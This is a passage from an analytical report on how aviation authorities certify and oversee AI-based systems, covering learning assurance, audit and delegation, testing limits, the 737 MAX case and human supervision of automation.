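*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a larger survey of attitudes by EASA. Over three weeks ending in January 2024, 231 aviation professionals rated eight hypothetical uses of AI from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance. The mean across all three was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint, and acceptance alone averaged 4.34. EASA says in its summary that two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use, but the count it gives, 171 of 231, is closer to three-quarters.

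The lowest-rated scenario, with a comfort score of 3.62, had AI take over an air traffic controller's role, with a risk that the controller would lose the skill to do the job. Respondents were convinced that they would lose abilities they did not practise and then be unable to recover the situation manually if the system failed. Controllers in TAPAS and ARTIMATION raised the same concern. The highest-rated scenario, at 4.88, was the allocation of airport terminals to airlines, which has little to do with safety.

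EASA recruited respondents through its AI community and online channels, and about three-quarters worked directly with AI, so they may not represent pilots and controllers in general. The survey also measured opinions about hypothetical cases. EASA can use the results to anticipate resistance, but people may not be able to supervise every use of AI they accept.

### Explaining under time pressure

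EASA's detailed objectives on explanations are still advisory as of December 2026, so the agency can decide project by project how much explanation to ask for. The trials give little support for a general duty to display reasons during urgent decisions. Controllers resolving conflicts said they had no time for explanations. In Zhang and colleagues' most urgent scenario, a passenger's heart attack over the sea, pilots tended to check a single airport and go there if they found no reason not to.

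Giving pilots information earlier looks more promising. In that scenario, pilots who had seen hints during normal flight and then received a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who received only the recommendation. The result is tentative (p = 0.07), but it fits pilots' routine practice of planning for diversions before they need them. It is also consistent with EASA's idea of latent explainability, in which users learn in advance how a system behaves.

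The content of the message matters as well as its timing. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed the pilots afterwards, 17 of the 32 wondered what information the system used, while only three wondered why it had made a particular recommendation. The Hanover error shows why the first question is important, since even a perfect explanation of the airports' scores would have left out traffic, which was not part of the scoring. The researchers had told the pilots beforehand that the AI used only the information in the table, but six of the eight who relied on recommendations and highlights still overlooked it. A short warning beside the recommendation, such as "traffic not considered", might work better than a general statement in training, but nobody has tested this.

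When there is more time, a system could withhold its recommendation until the pilot has made a first choice, or ask the pilot why the advice might be wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* favours such safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that they are effective but users dislike them. A crew with thirty seconds to answer a controller would hardly have time to use one.

An authority could therefore accept a very short message for urgent decisions, as long as fuller explanations are available in training and afterwards. If an applicant claims explanations will help the crew catch the system's errors, the authority should ask for a trial that includes such errors under realistic time pressure. Without that evidence, the safety assessment should assume the crew will sometimes follow wrong advice, and the applicant will need another way to limit the harm.

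## What evidence must a developer produce, and who checks it?

Most checks on an aviation system take place before it enters service, and the developer's employees carry out many of them. The authority decides how far to rely on those employees, examines a sample of their work and keeps the right to see the rest. These rules are binding and apply to AI like any other system. As of December 2026, the texts on what evidence for AI systems should contain were all guidance, proposals or drafts.

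### What "audit" means in aviation

During development, the authority's specialists review a project at agreed points. For software, EASA and the FAA commonly hold four reviews, covering the plans, the design and code in progress, the tests, and the finished package. Reviewers check a sample of the work. For example, they might choose one requirement, ask for its code and tests, and look further if a link between them is missing. For a trained model, the early reviews matter most because a gap in the data takes far more work to fix after training than before.

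The authority also audits the organisation. In the EU, a company that wants to certify an airliner normally needs a design organisation approval under Part 21, the binding regulation on certifying aircraft and their parts. EASA examines the company's management, procedures and staff before granting the approval. It then keeps inspecting, normally in cycles of no more than two years, and can restrict or withdraw the approval if the company doesn't correct the problems EASA finds.

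An air traffic service provider that plans to change its equipment or procedures must notify its authority, which decides whether to review the safety argument. Under the 2017 EU regulation, that decision depends on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. The safety argument for a provider's first AI tool would probably count as unfamiliar.

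### Who checks on the authority's behalf

An approved European design organisation must have someone other than the author check each document that shows compliance. The checker may work in the same department as the author, so the check is independent of the author but not of the organisation. The organisation must also monitor whether its staff follow its procedures.

EASA decides for each project how much of the evidence to verify itself. Part 21 requires it to consider how novel, complex and critical the design is, and how well the organisation has performed before. EASA is therefore likely to check a company's first neural network closely, and may check later ones much less.

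Approved organisations can also approve minor changes to their designs without asking EASA. If a company classified retraining its runway camera's model as a minor change, it could put the new weights into service without EASA's approval, even though retraining can change the model's output for any image. EASA should decide how to classify retraining when it first approves the system.

The United States goes further and lets company employees act for the FAA. Large manufacturers hold an organisation designation authorisation, under which selected staff find that a design complies with the rules on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Congress tightened this arrangement in December 2020, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act:

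- The FAA must approve each of these employees individually, and must assign its own specialists to advise those who make compliance findings.
- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty.
- For a critical design feature of a large aeroplane, the FAA may not delegate compliance findings until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour, except in routine matters.

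A feature is critical if its failure, alone or together with other failures, could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. Most failures of the first AI systems will not be that severe on their own. But if the camera misses a vehicle on the runway and something else also fails, the result could be a collision, so the FAA may still have to review the developer's assumptions about how pilots respond to the camera.

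The law has not made these employees fully independent. In February 2024, an expert panel that the Act required reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that retaliation was still possible through their pay and their ranking for layoffs.

No rule requires an AI auditor from outside this system. EU law lets authorities give certification and oversight tasks to accredited "qualified entities", which may not take part in designing, making or maintaining the products they assess. An authority without AI specialists could use such an entity. American manufacturers can hire independent engineers, but only engineers the FAA has appointed can make findings on its behalf. The notified bodies that assess some high-risk products under the AI Act have no role in certifying aircraft equipment.

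### From operating conditions to training data

In its Issue 02 guidance, EASA mainly asks developers to provide learning assurance for the AI part of a system. The process is W-shaped, with two V-shaped cycles. In the first, the developer goes from requirements to data to a trained model and verifies it. In the second, the developer installs the model on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again.

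The developer first describes where and how people will use the system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) separates the operating conditions of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its AI component, which needs finer detail. For the runway camera, the system-level conditions might be daylight, visibility above two kilometres and a paved runway. The ODD would add the angle of the sun, the brightness of the image and the size of a vehicle in pixels. It should give the range and expected distribution of each value, and the developer must decide what the camera does outside those ranges.

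Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets these objectives without naming tools or methods for meeting them. They propose a standard table for recording the conditions. When they tested it on an open-source collision avoidance system, the resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier attempts. They say the table covers only some of the objectives.

The ODD then determines what data the developer needs. Suppose it has six conditions, such as light, weather and distance, each divided into five ranges. That makes 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and 100 images of each would total about 1.6 million. A developer could instead cover only every pair of ranges from different conditions, of which there are 375, but might then miss combinations of three, such as a grey truck in fog at dusk.

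Making data complete can also conflict with keeping it representative. If fog occurs on one landing in a hundred, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about 100 foggy ones, which may be too few to train on. The developer can collect extra foggy images for training, but must weight the test results to reflect how often fog really occurs.

Data must also be accurate and correctly labeled, and the developer must record where each item came from. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that developers should use data from pilots' recorded flights only with the pilots' collective consent, and never to punish them or for commercial gain beyond the system originally certified. If airlines accepted those terms, developers would find it harder to reuse one project's data in the next.

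Developers divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for measuring the final model's performance. EASA told Halldale that its November 2025 proposal would require these sets to be independent. A random split of camera images would not achieve this, because one frame might go into the training set and an almost identical frame, taken a tenth of a second later, into the test set. Splitting by flight or airport is much safer.

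The test set loses its value if developers use it repeatedly. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the camera's network, all with a true error rate of 1 per cent, and measures each on the same 10,000 images. The results will vary by chance, and the best version will typically show an error rate of about 0.8 per cent. If the team reports that figure, it understates the true error rate by a fifth. An auditor should therefore ask how many times the team ran the test, as well as for the result.

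### From the trained model to the aircraft

Training produces mostly records, such as the network's structure, its settings, the software used and the results of each run. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain that a developer who wants credit for the training software must qualify it, meaning show that it works reliably enough for that purpose. They write that EASA prefers developers to rely on that software as little as possible and to concentrate on the fixed model it produces.

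The developer then uses the test set to check whether that model meets its requirements. Issue 02 also calls for limits on how much worse the model might perform on new data, and for tests of its response to small disturbances and adverse conditions. For the camera, these might include a smear on the lens or low sun behind the vehicle.

A model that passes these tests may still behave differently in the aircraft, because developers train on powerful computers and then often shrink the network for avionics, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Suppose a camera system reports a vehicle when the model's score exceeds 0.500. If rounding moves a score from 0.503 to 0.498, the alert disappears. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, a 2025 paper on a chip design for running neural networks, treats proof that translation preserves the program's meaning as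 a certification requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that no one can check this match on the software or the chip alone, so the developer must test them together. Under EASA's guidance, if the hardware later changes, the developer must work out which parts of the evidence to redo.

Configuration control ties each installed model to the data, code and settings that produced it. If someone later discovers that a supplier labelled snow ploughs as buildings, the records should show which models were trained on those images and which aircraft carry those models. Without such records, an investigator could not be sure which model was running on the day of an accident.

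The last step is to check that the verification was adequate. Coverage measures are little help in assessing a neural network, so the developer must recheck every earlier step, confirming that the ODD still matches the intended use, that the data covers it, that the data sets stayed separate and that every requirement has a test result. Someone who did not build the model should do this, because its builders have already judged their own data to be adequate.

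### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been working since 2019 on a common method for producing this evidence. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. Once authorities recognised it, it would be a voluntary means of compliance, as DO-178C is for software.

The standard missed its June 2026 publication date. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, reported that a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments and that a second would follow in March 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. The delay affects EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its own rulemaking, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA's first consultation had closed months before the original June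 date.

The draft presented in August 2025 covers aircraft, drones and air traffic equipment, but only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It goes no higher than DAL C and the equivalent levels for ground systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. If a safety assessment puts the AI component above level C, the applicant cannot use the standard.

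According to the presentation, an installed model is ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". The presentation also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. These statements are compatible if the requirement includes an error rate. The camera's software would then be correct if it faithfully ran a model that missed no more vehicles than the requirement allowed. Justifying the allowed error rate is the hard part, and the standard leaves this to the safety assessment of the whole system.

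The draft contains little on explainability. The group's 2021 statement of concerns listed it as a problem for both designers and end users, but the draft leaves out human factors, and so omits most of what a pilot or controller would need. The development processes that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe cover requirements, data, model design, validation and verification, with no separate process for explanation. An applicant could follow the entire standard and still need other evidence for EASA's explainability objectives. The draft also leaves out information security. EUROCAE plans separate reports on security and human factors by the end of 2026, and on reinforcement learning by mid-2027.

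The FAA objects that the standard emphasises the development process rather than evaluation of the installed model. It wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of the finished model, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list as precision, behaviour inside and outside the ODD, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and completeness of the data. The objection has some merit, because a team can follow every step and still produce a poor model. But testing the finished model also has limits, which are easy to calculate.

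### How much can testing prove?

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate still plausible after n hours without a failure, set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

The rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The table applies this bound to the usual targets for large aeroplanes, assuming a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

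| Severity | Target per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | About five weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a developer aiming for 10⁻⁵ would need 474,000 hours instead of 300,000. No developer has 1,000 aircraft before approval, and with ten test aircraft flying at the same rate, even the 10⁻⁵ target would take ten years.

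The hours must also resemble real service and include situations in which the system could fail. A runway camera could fly for 300,000 hours and hardly ever encounter a vehicle on the runway, so those hours would provide almost no evidence about how often it misses vehicles. A better test would count encounters with vehicles, most of them staged, recorded or simulated. After retraining, the developer cannot automatically count the old model's hours as evidence for the new one.

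Butler and Finelli of NASA made the same argument about ordinary software in the early 1990s. Since then, aviation has continued to rely on disciplined development and fault-tolerant designs.

Process evidence can reveal errors that testing would miss. If the people labelling images overlooked white trucks in snow, the mistake would appear in both the training and test sets. The camera would learn to ignore such trucks, and the test would count this as correct. An auditor could find the problem in an afternoon by checking a sample of snowy images.

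System architecture can reduce the reliability the model needs. Suppose the camera misses a vehicle at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a separate check, based on position signals from airport vehicles, fails to catch one in 10,000 of those misses. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A developer could support the one-in-10,000 figure with about 30,000 staged misses, all of them caught. But if 1 per cent of the camera's misses involve contractors' trucks, which look unusual and carry no transmitter, the check will miss those trucks too. The combined rate is then at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times higher. The assessment therefore depends on finding causes that could make both protections fail together.

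Service experience could add evidence later. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the blog commentary on EASA's proposed Issue 03, describes "shadow operations" that gather real-world data. If the whole fleet in the table ran a system this way, with no one acting on its output, a year without a failure would support a failure rate of about 10⁻⁶. That is useful for level C but a thousand times higher than the target for catastrophic failures.

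### What MLEAP looked for

EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project, to identify practical means of compliance for learning assurance. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out with EU funding, and EASA published the final report in 2024. The project addressed generalisation (whether a model performs as well on new data as in tests), the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness.

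A simple calculation shows why generalisation needed research. For a finished model and m independent test cases, a standard bound says with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

√(ln 20 / 2m)

With 10,000 test images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, and it applies only to conditions like those in the test images. A guarantee based on the training data alone would need no separate test set, but it is less dependable for large networks. The simplest such bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced. With a million weights of 8 bits each, there are 2^8,000,000 possible networks, and the margin for 100,000 training images is about 530 percentage points. This guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, but for large networks these are still less dependable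 than a separate test set.

Average and worst-case robustness can differ in a similar way. If a developer makes 300 random small changes to an image and none alters the camera system's output, the 3/n rule suggests that fewer than 1 per cent of such changes would. But one particular change, such as a reflection in a certain spot, could still make the system miss a truck. Formal verification can rule this out only in limited cases.

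Applicants do not yet have a settled set of methods from MLEAP. Werner and colleagues still found no regulatory guidance on tools in February 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the US report published that June, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. For now, each applicant has to propose its own tests and persuade the authority that they are enough.

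### The ethics-based assessment

Issue 02 also calls for an ethics-based assessment, which has no close counterpart in ordinary certification. EASA adapted it from a checklist that an EU expert group published in 2020. Waller's slides from November 2025 list its topics as emotional attachment to the system, privacy, unfair bias, effects on society and the environment, gaps in competence, and loss of skills. The slides also link the assessment to the AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight.

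Much of this would be brief for the runway camera. Privacy matters if the images show recognisable ground staff, and loss of skills matters if pilots stop checking the runway themselves. A program that grades trainee pilots would need far more work on bias, because it could mark down people whose accents or habits were rare in its training data.

An annex to Issue 02 has a set of questions on accountability, a topic the slides omit. The original EU checklist includes questions on whether the developer has made the system auditable by recording how it was built, where its data came from and what it does in use. Other questions cover whether independent third parties can audit the system, whether outsiders can report faults or bias, and whether people harmed by it can obtain redress. A developer with good learning assurance records could easily answer the first question. The question about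 third parties is harder because aviation gives outsiders no right to inspect a manufacturer's evidence.

The answers to these questions do not determine who is legally liable after an accident. In its September 2026 paper, EASA asks who "remains responsible for the decision or action" when a Level 3 system operates largely by itself, but does not suggest an answer.

### Do auditors have the expertise and the access?

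Auditors in this system may be unable to judge the evidence they review. A specialist who has spent 20 years tracing requirements into code may not notice that test data has leaked into the training set. The developer's staff usually know the model better than anyone at the authority, and delegation makes the authority more dependent on them.

Authorities have mostly responded by learning from industry. In early projects, EASA worked with Daedalean on visual landing guidance and with Boeing on automatic taxiing. The FAA held technical meetings with developers in 2022 and 2023, which shaped its 2024 roadmap. Both authorities are helping to write ED-324. Working with industry is probably the quickest way for authorities to gain expertise, but it also means they learn what good evidence looks like from the companies whose evidence they will judge.

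Training for other authorities is at an earlier stage. Before its 2025 AI conference, EASA held a session for officials from Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, mainly to explain its roadmap. In September 2026 it advised authorities in Asia and the Pacific to set up groups with expertise in certification, data, cybersecurity and human factors, and to talk informally with applicants before they formally apply. In the United States, the 2020 Act authorised money for the FAA to recruit software and human factors specialists. This evidence does not show how many people at EASA or the FAA could audit a training set today.

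Part 21 entitles EASA to see an applicant's records and data, and obliges the applicant to arrange the same access to its suppliers. This works when a supplier builds a model for the project, but less well when the applicant starts from a general-purpose model bought from a technology company, which may refuse to reveal its training data or may not have kept full records. The applicant would then have to find another supplier or limit what the system relies on the model to do.

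An authority could lessen both problems by keeping its own test set. It might commission 30,000 runway encounters from an independent laboratory, keep them secret and run the applicant's finished model on them. If the model detected every vehicle, the authority could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 under those conditions, without relying on the developer's account of how it had used its data. The set would be expensive, and the authority would have to replace it once developers had learned too much about its contents. Neither EASA's guidance nor the draft standard calls for one.

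## How much control must a human keep, and can people exercise it?

EASA's 2024 guidance allows human authority to range from full at AI Levels 1 and 2A to none at Level 3B. The guidance is still advisory as of December 2026, but older, binding rules already govern much of what happens in an airliner cockpit, and they assume that two pilots are there to take over. The evidence that people can take over reliably is weak. In experiments, people often miss errors made by automation that usually works, and Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond contributed to two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

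### Cockpit rules that already bind

The EU's air operations regulation, (EU) No 965/2012, requires two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet aeroplane and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). Some turboprops may fly with one pilot. Only licensed people count towards the minimum crew, so an AI-based system cannot fill either seat.

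The EU's rules of the air give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. But the pilot must immediately follow a climb or descent command from the automated collision avoidance system, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

The specification CS 25.1302 requires equipment on large aeroplanes to help crews manage errors, behave predictably and unambiguously, and let the crew intervene in a way suited to the task. A separate specification for autopilots requires a quick way to disconnect them and a warning when they disconnect. Both bind a manufacturer once they are part of the certification basis for its aircraft.

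CS 25.1302 does not cover slips in handling the aircraft manually, because it assumes that pilots have the necessary skill. EASA expects slips to matter more as AI-based systems require more approvals. For example, a pilot who has accepted many routine suggestions may press "accept" on the next one before reading it.

### Who decides at each AI Level

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The table summarises how the 2024 guidance, Issue 02, divides authority.

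| AI Level | Who decides | When the person can intervene | What the system must provide | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | The person | At any time, by ignoring the output | Information or options | The person never gives it up |
| 2A | The person, or the system under the person's direction | At every decision and action | Feedback in time to check or veto | The person overrides, for example by abandoning an automatic landing |
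| 2B | Both, with some decisions left to the system | At every action | A shared picture of the situation and of who is doing what | The person takes a task back |
| 3A | The system | After an alert, when safety requires it | The alert, and enough information to judge whether to override | The person regains partial or full authority, depending on the planned operation |
| 3B | The system | Never | Nothing, as there is no end user | It does not |

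The step from 2A to 2B is larger than it looks, because the pilot can no longer check every decision before it takes effect. At 2B the system makes some decisions on its own, and the pilot can stop the resulting action only if they notice it.

EASA's human-factors objectives, numbered HF-01 to HF-34, translate this into design work. Several bear directly on control:

- Under HF-03, the system must be able to revise its picture of the situation when the user corrects it.
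- Under HF-04, it must ask the user to cross-check any decision that procedures would normally have a second person verify.
- Under HF-09, tasks can move during the flight. A pilot might hand over the radio for the rest of the journey, or ask for a single check while busy.
- Under HF-31 to HF-33, the system must diagnose its own failure, propose a remedy and help the user carry it out.

Objective HF-07 requires the system to monitor the user. It must detect poor decisions when time is short, possibly by picking up stress in the user's voice, and then alert and assist the user. This could catch a real error, but it also gives a hurried pilot another alert to deal with.

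EASA warns that when tasks move between users and an AI system, users may believe the system is doing a job that is still theirs. For example, if a pilot hands the radio over to the system, somebody must decide whether that includes changing frequency. The applicant has to make the division of tasks clear to the user.

### Handing control back

Automation tends to hand back control when conditions have become too difficult for it. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had full authority throughout, but the French investigators found that they never understood that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing 228 people.

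Objective HF-04 calls for "timely intervention" but doesn't specify how many seconds that means, so each applicant must propose a figure and defend it. A sensible approach would be to surprise crews in a simulator and measure how long they take to recover the aircraft, considering the slow responses as well as the average. If most crews need 8 seconds but one in twenty needs 25, a 10-second warning is too short.

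EASA suggests monitoring the AI's output and switching to a traditional system when something looks wrong, so control does not have to go straight to a person. For example, an aircraft could revert to a conventional autopilot that holds height and heading while the crew works out what has happened. EASA allows such safeguards to make up for gaps in explainability or learning assurance, but not for a weak safety assessment.

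### A supervisor who is remote or absent

The draft Issue 03 extends the guidance to operations in which the end user is remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft provides for both remote oversight, in which a person steps in after an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system does what a human overseer would do. Both are meant to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight (Article 14).

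Delegated oversight fits poorly with the wording of Article 14, which refers to oversight by natural persons. EASA wrote in 2023 that autonomous products might first need a change to the article. Aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account, so the Commission may have room to accept a substitute. An independent monitor can be a good safeguard, but calling it human oversight would be misleading because no person is watching.

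Remote oversight depends on how many aircraft one person supervises. Suppose someone oversees 20 drones, each of which raises an alert once every ten hours, and each alert takes three minutes to resolve. The supervisor then handles two alerts an hour on average, which takes six minutes, so about one alert in ten arrives while they are busy with another. That may be tolerable. But if a storm triggers all 20 alerts at once, the last drone waits 57 minutes, a delay that an applicant would miss by reporting only the average workload.

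### Is the system a teammate or a tool?

EASA, the FAA and Europe's pilots disagree about what to call a system that shares decisions with a pilot, and the choice of word affects design and training.

EASA's guidance provides for human-AI teaming and predicts that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates". Airlines use crew resource management training to teach pilots to speak up, question each other and divide work, because many accidents happened when crews did not. The best argument for teaming is that a system that took over part of a pilot's job without any of these abilities would remove a check that aviation spent decades building. EASA therefore asks for a counterpart to this training and wants Level 2B systems to argue for their proposals.

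The FAA rejects this language in its non-binding 2024 roadmap. It says AI "cannot be a copilot" because treating AI as a colleague blurs the designer's responsibility for what the system does and suggests that the system will fail as a person does. A tired copilot becomes slow and forgetful in ways that a captain can recognise, while a neural network may identify runways correctly a thousand times and then misidentify one with high confidence in low sun. The FAA wants pilots to learn the system's modes and malfunctions, and to remember that they cannot reason or negotiate with it.

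The European Cockpit Association goes further and wants humans to remain the only decision-makers, with full oversight and final responsibility. It told Halldale that people can anticipate situations, whereas an AI-based system may stop responding at the edge of its operational design domain, or generate a made-up solution without alerting the user. It also makes sense that people who carry the final responsibility want to make the final decision.

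A Level 2B system might reroute an aircraft around a storm. EASA's guidance would let it change the route itself, provided the crew could follow its reasons and reverse the change. The FAA's principles would not forbid the function, but the FAA would assess it as automation, hold the designer responsible for its behaviour and give no credit for teamwork between the crew and the system. The pilots' association would want the crew to approve the new route first. Waiting for approval does little harm when the storm is 20 minutes away, but more when a system has two seconds to avoid another aircraft. Applied literally, the association's principle would also rule out some protections that airliners have carried for decades, such as software that stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

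The FAA has the better case on language. EASA has partly conceded the point, since its guidance calls the machine's version of situation awareness "situation representation" in order "to avoid personification of AI". But the abilities EASA asks for are useful whatever they are called. A system that shows its reasons and accepts corrections is safer than one that does neither, and an applicant can build one without describing it to pilots as a colleague.

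### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high. The software was conventional, with no learned model involved, and did what Boeing had specified.

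Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that sets the aircraft's balance. The first version moved it by at most 0.6 degrees and required two different measurements to activate. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the measurements, which left the system relying on a single angle-of-attack sensor. This sensor measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot corrected it.

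Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic. That rating depended on how pilots responded. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed crews would readily recognise the movement, pull back on the controls, trim away the extra force and, if the problem continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the expected response time was four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

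Boeing had tested the stabiliser's movement in a simulator, but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, that failure also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air crew had to find the cause while dealing with these warnings, and without knowing that MCAS existed, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

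The Indonesian investigators' final report shows how much the outcome depended on who was in the cockpit. The aircraft had the same fault the previous evening, but that crew, with a third pilot on board, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and reached Jakarta. The next morning, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the missing information and a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor.

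Boeing had warned airlines about the problem before the Ethiopian flight. The crew switched off the motor, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel that moves the stabiliser. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The US and French investigation agencies agreed about MCAS's role but objected that the report gave too little attention to how the crew handled thrust and trim. Even if they are right, Boeing had relied on pilots to respond in a way that a qualified crew, warned in advance, did not manage.

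Delegation weakened the check on these assumptions. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2021 that key FAA certification engineers had not known that MCAS had been made more powerful. The House committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. After the two crashes, Congress tightened the rules on delegation in the 2020 certification law.

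The corrected software compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and can never move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the control column. These changes require nothing more of the pilot. They correct a circular argument, in which the expected pilot response lowered the severity rating and the lower rating then justified a design that depended on that response. An applicant for an AI-based system could repeat the mistake by rating a missed vehicle on the runway as minor because the pilot is expected to see it. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and they should ask this before accepting the rating.

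### How well people watch reliable machines

In the 1940s Mackworth, a psychologist working for Britain's Royal Air Force, made an early measurement of how well people keep watch. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. Boredom and fatigue set in quickly, even though the volunteers knew they were being scored. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second.

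Automation also makes oversight harder because people adjust their attention to how reliable a system seems. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 non-pilot volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, but pilots rarely have only one task.

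Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who flew a simulator with and without a computer aid that pointed out important events. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the same gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

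Professional experience only partly protects against automation-related errors. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about 55 per cent of the events that the automation had failed to flag. All the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although other instruments showed no fire. A later study with students found that two people working together made about as many such errors as one person alone.

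These experiments include several failures in an hour or two, whereas a certified system might fail once in a career, so real supervisors could be less alert than the volunteers. They could also perform better, because a real engine fire is dangerous and training has changed since the 1990s. The percentages are a warning that the problem may be large, but they should not be used directly in a safety assessment.

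A pilot who supervises automation and notices a failure must still be able to fly. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, generally flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map and recognising a failed instrument. An AI system that takes over planning and diagnosis would affect those weaker skills first.

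### What a supervisor adds to safety

The combined risk of a system and its supervisor is

P(undetected error) = P(system errs) × P(person misses it, given that the system has erred)

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour.

| Share of errors the person misses | Undetected errors per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 per cent | 10⁻⁶ |
| 41 per cent, as with the students' aid | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
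| 67 per cent, as with the constantly reliable monitor | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

To get from 10⁻⁵ to the usual target for hazardous failures, the human supervisor would have to miss fewer than one error in a hundred. At the miss rates in the last two rows, supervision reduces the risk by less than a factor of three.

The share of errors the crew misses also changes with the system's error rate. If engineers cut the system's errors tenfold, from one in 1,000 flights to one in 10,000, but the crew grows less watchful and misses half of them instead of a tenth, the rate of missed errors only halves, from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight.

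Shared errors do more damage still. Imagine a supervisor who misses just 1 per cent of a runway camera's errors in clear weather. If a tenth of the camera's errors happen in fog so thick that the pilot sees nothing either, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

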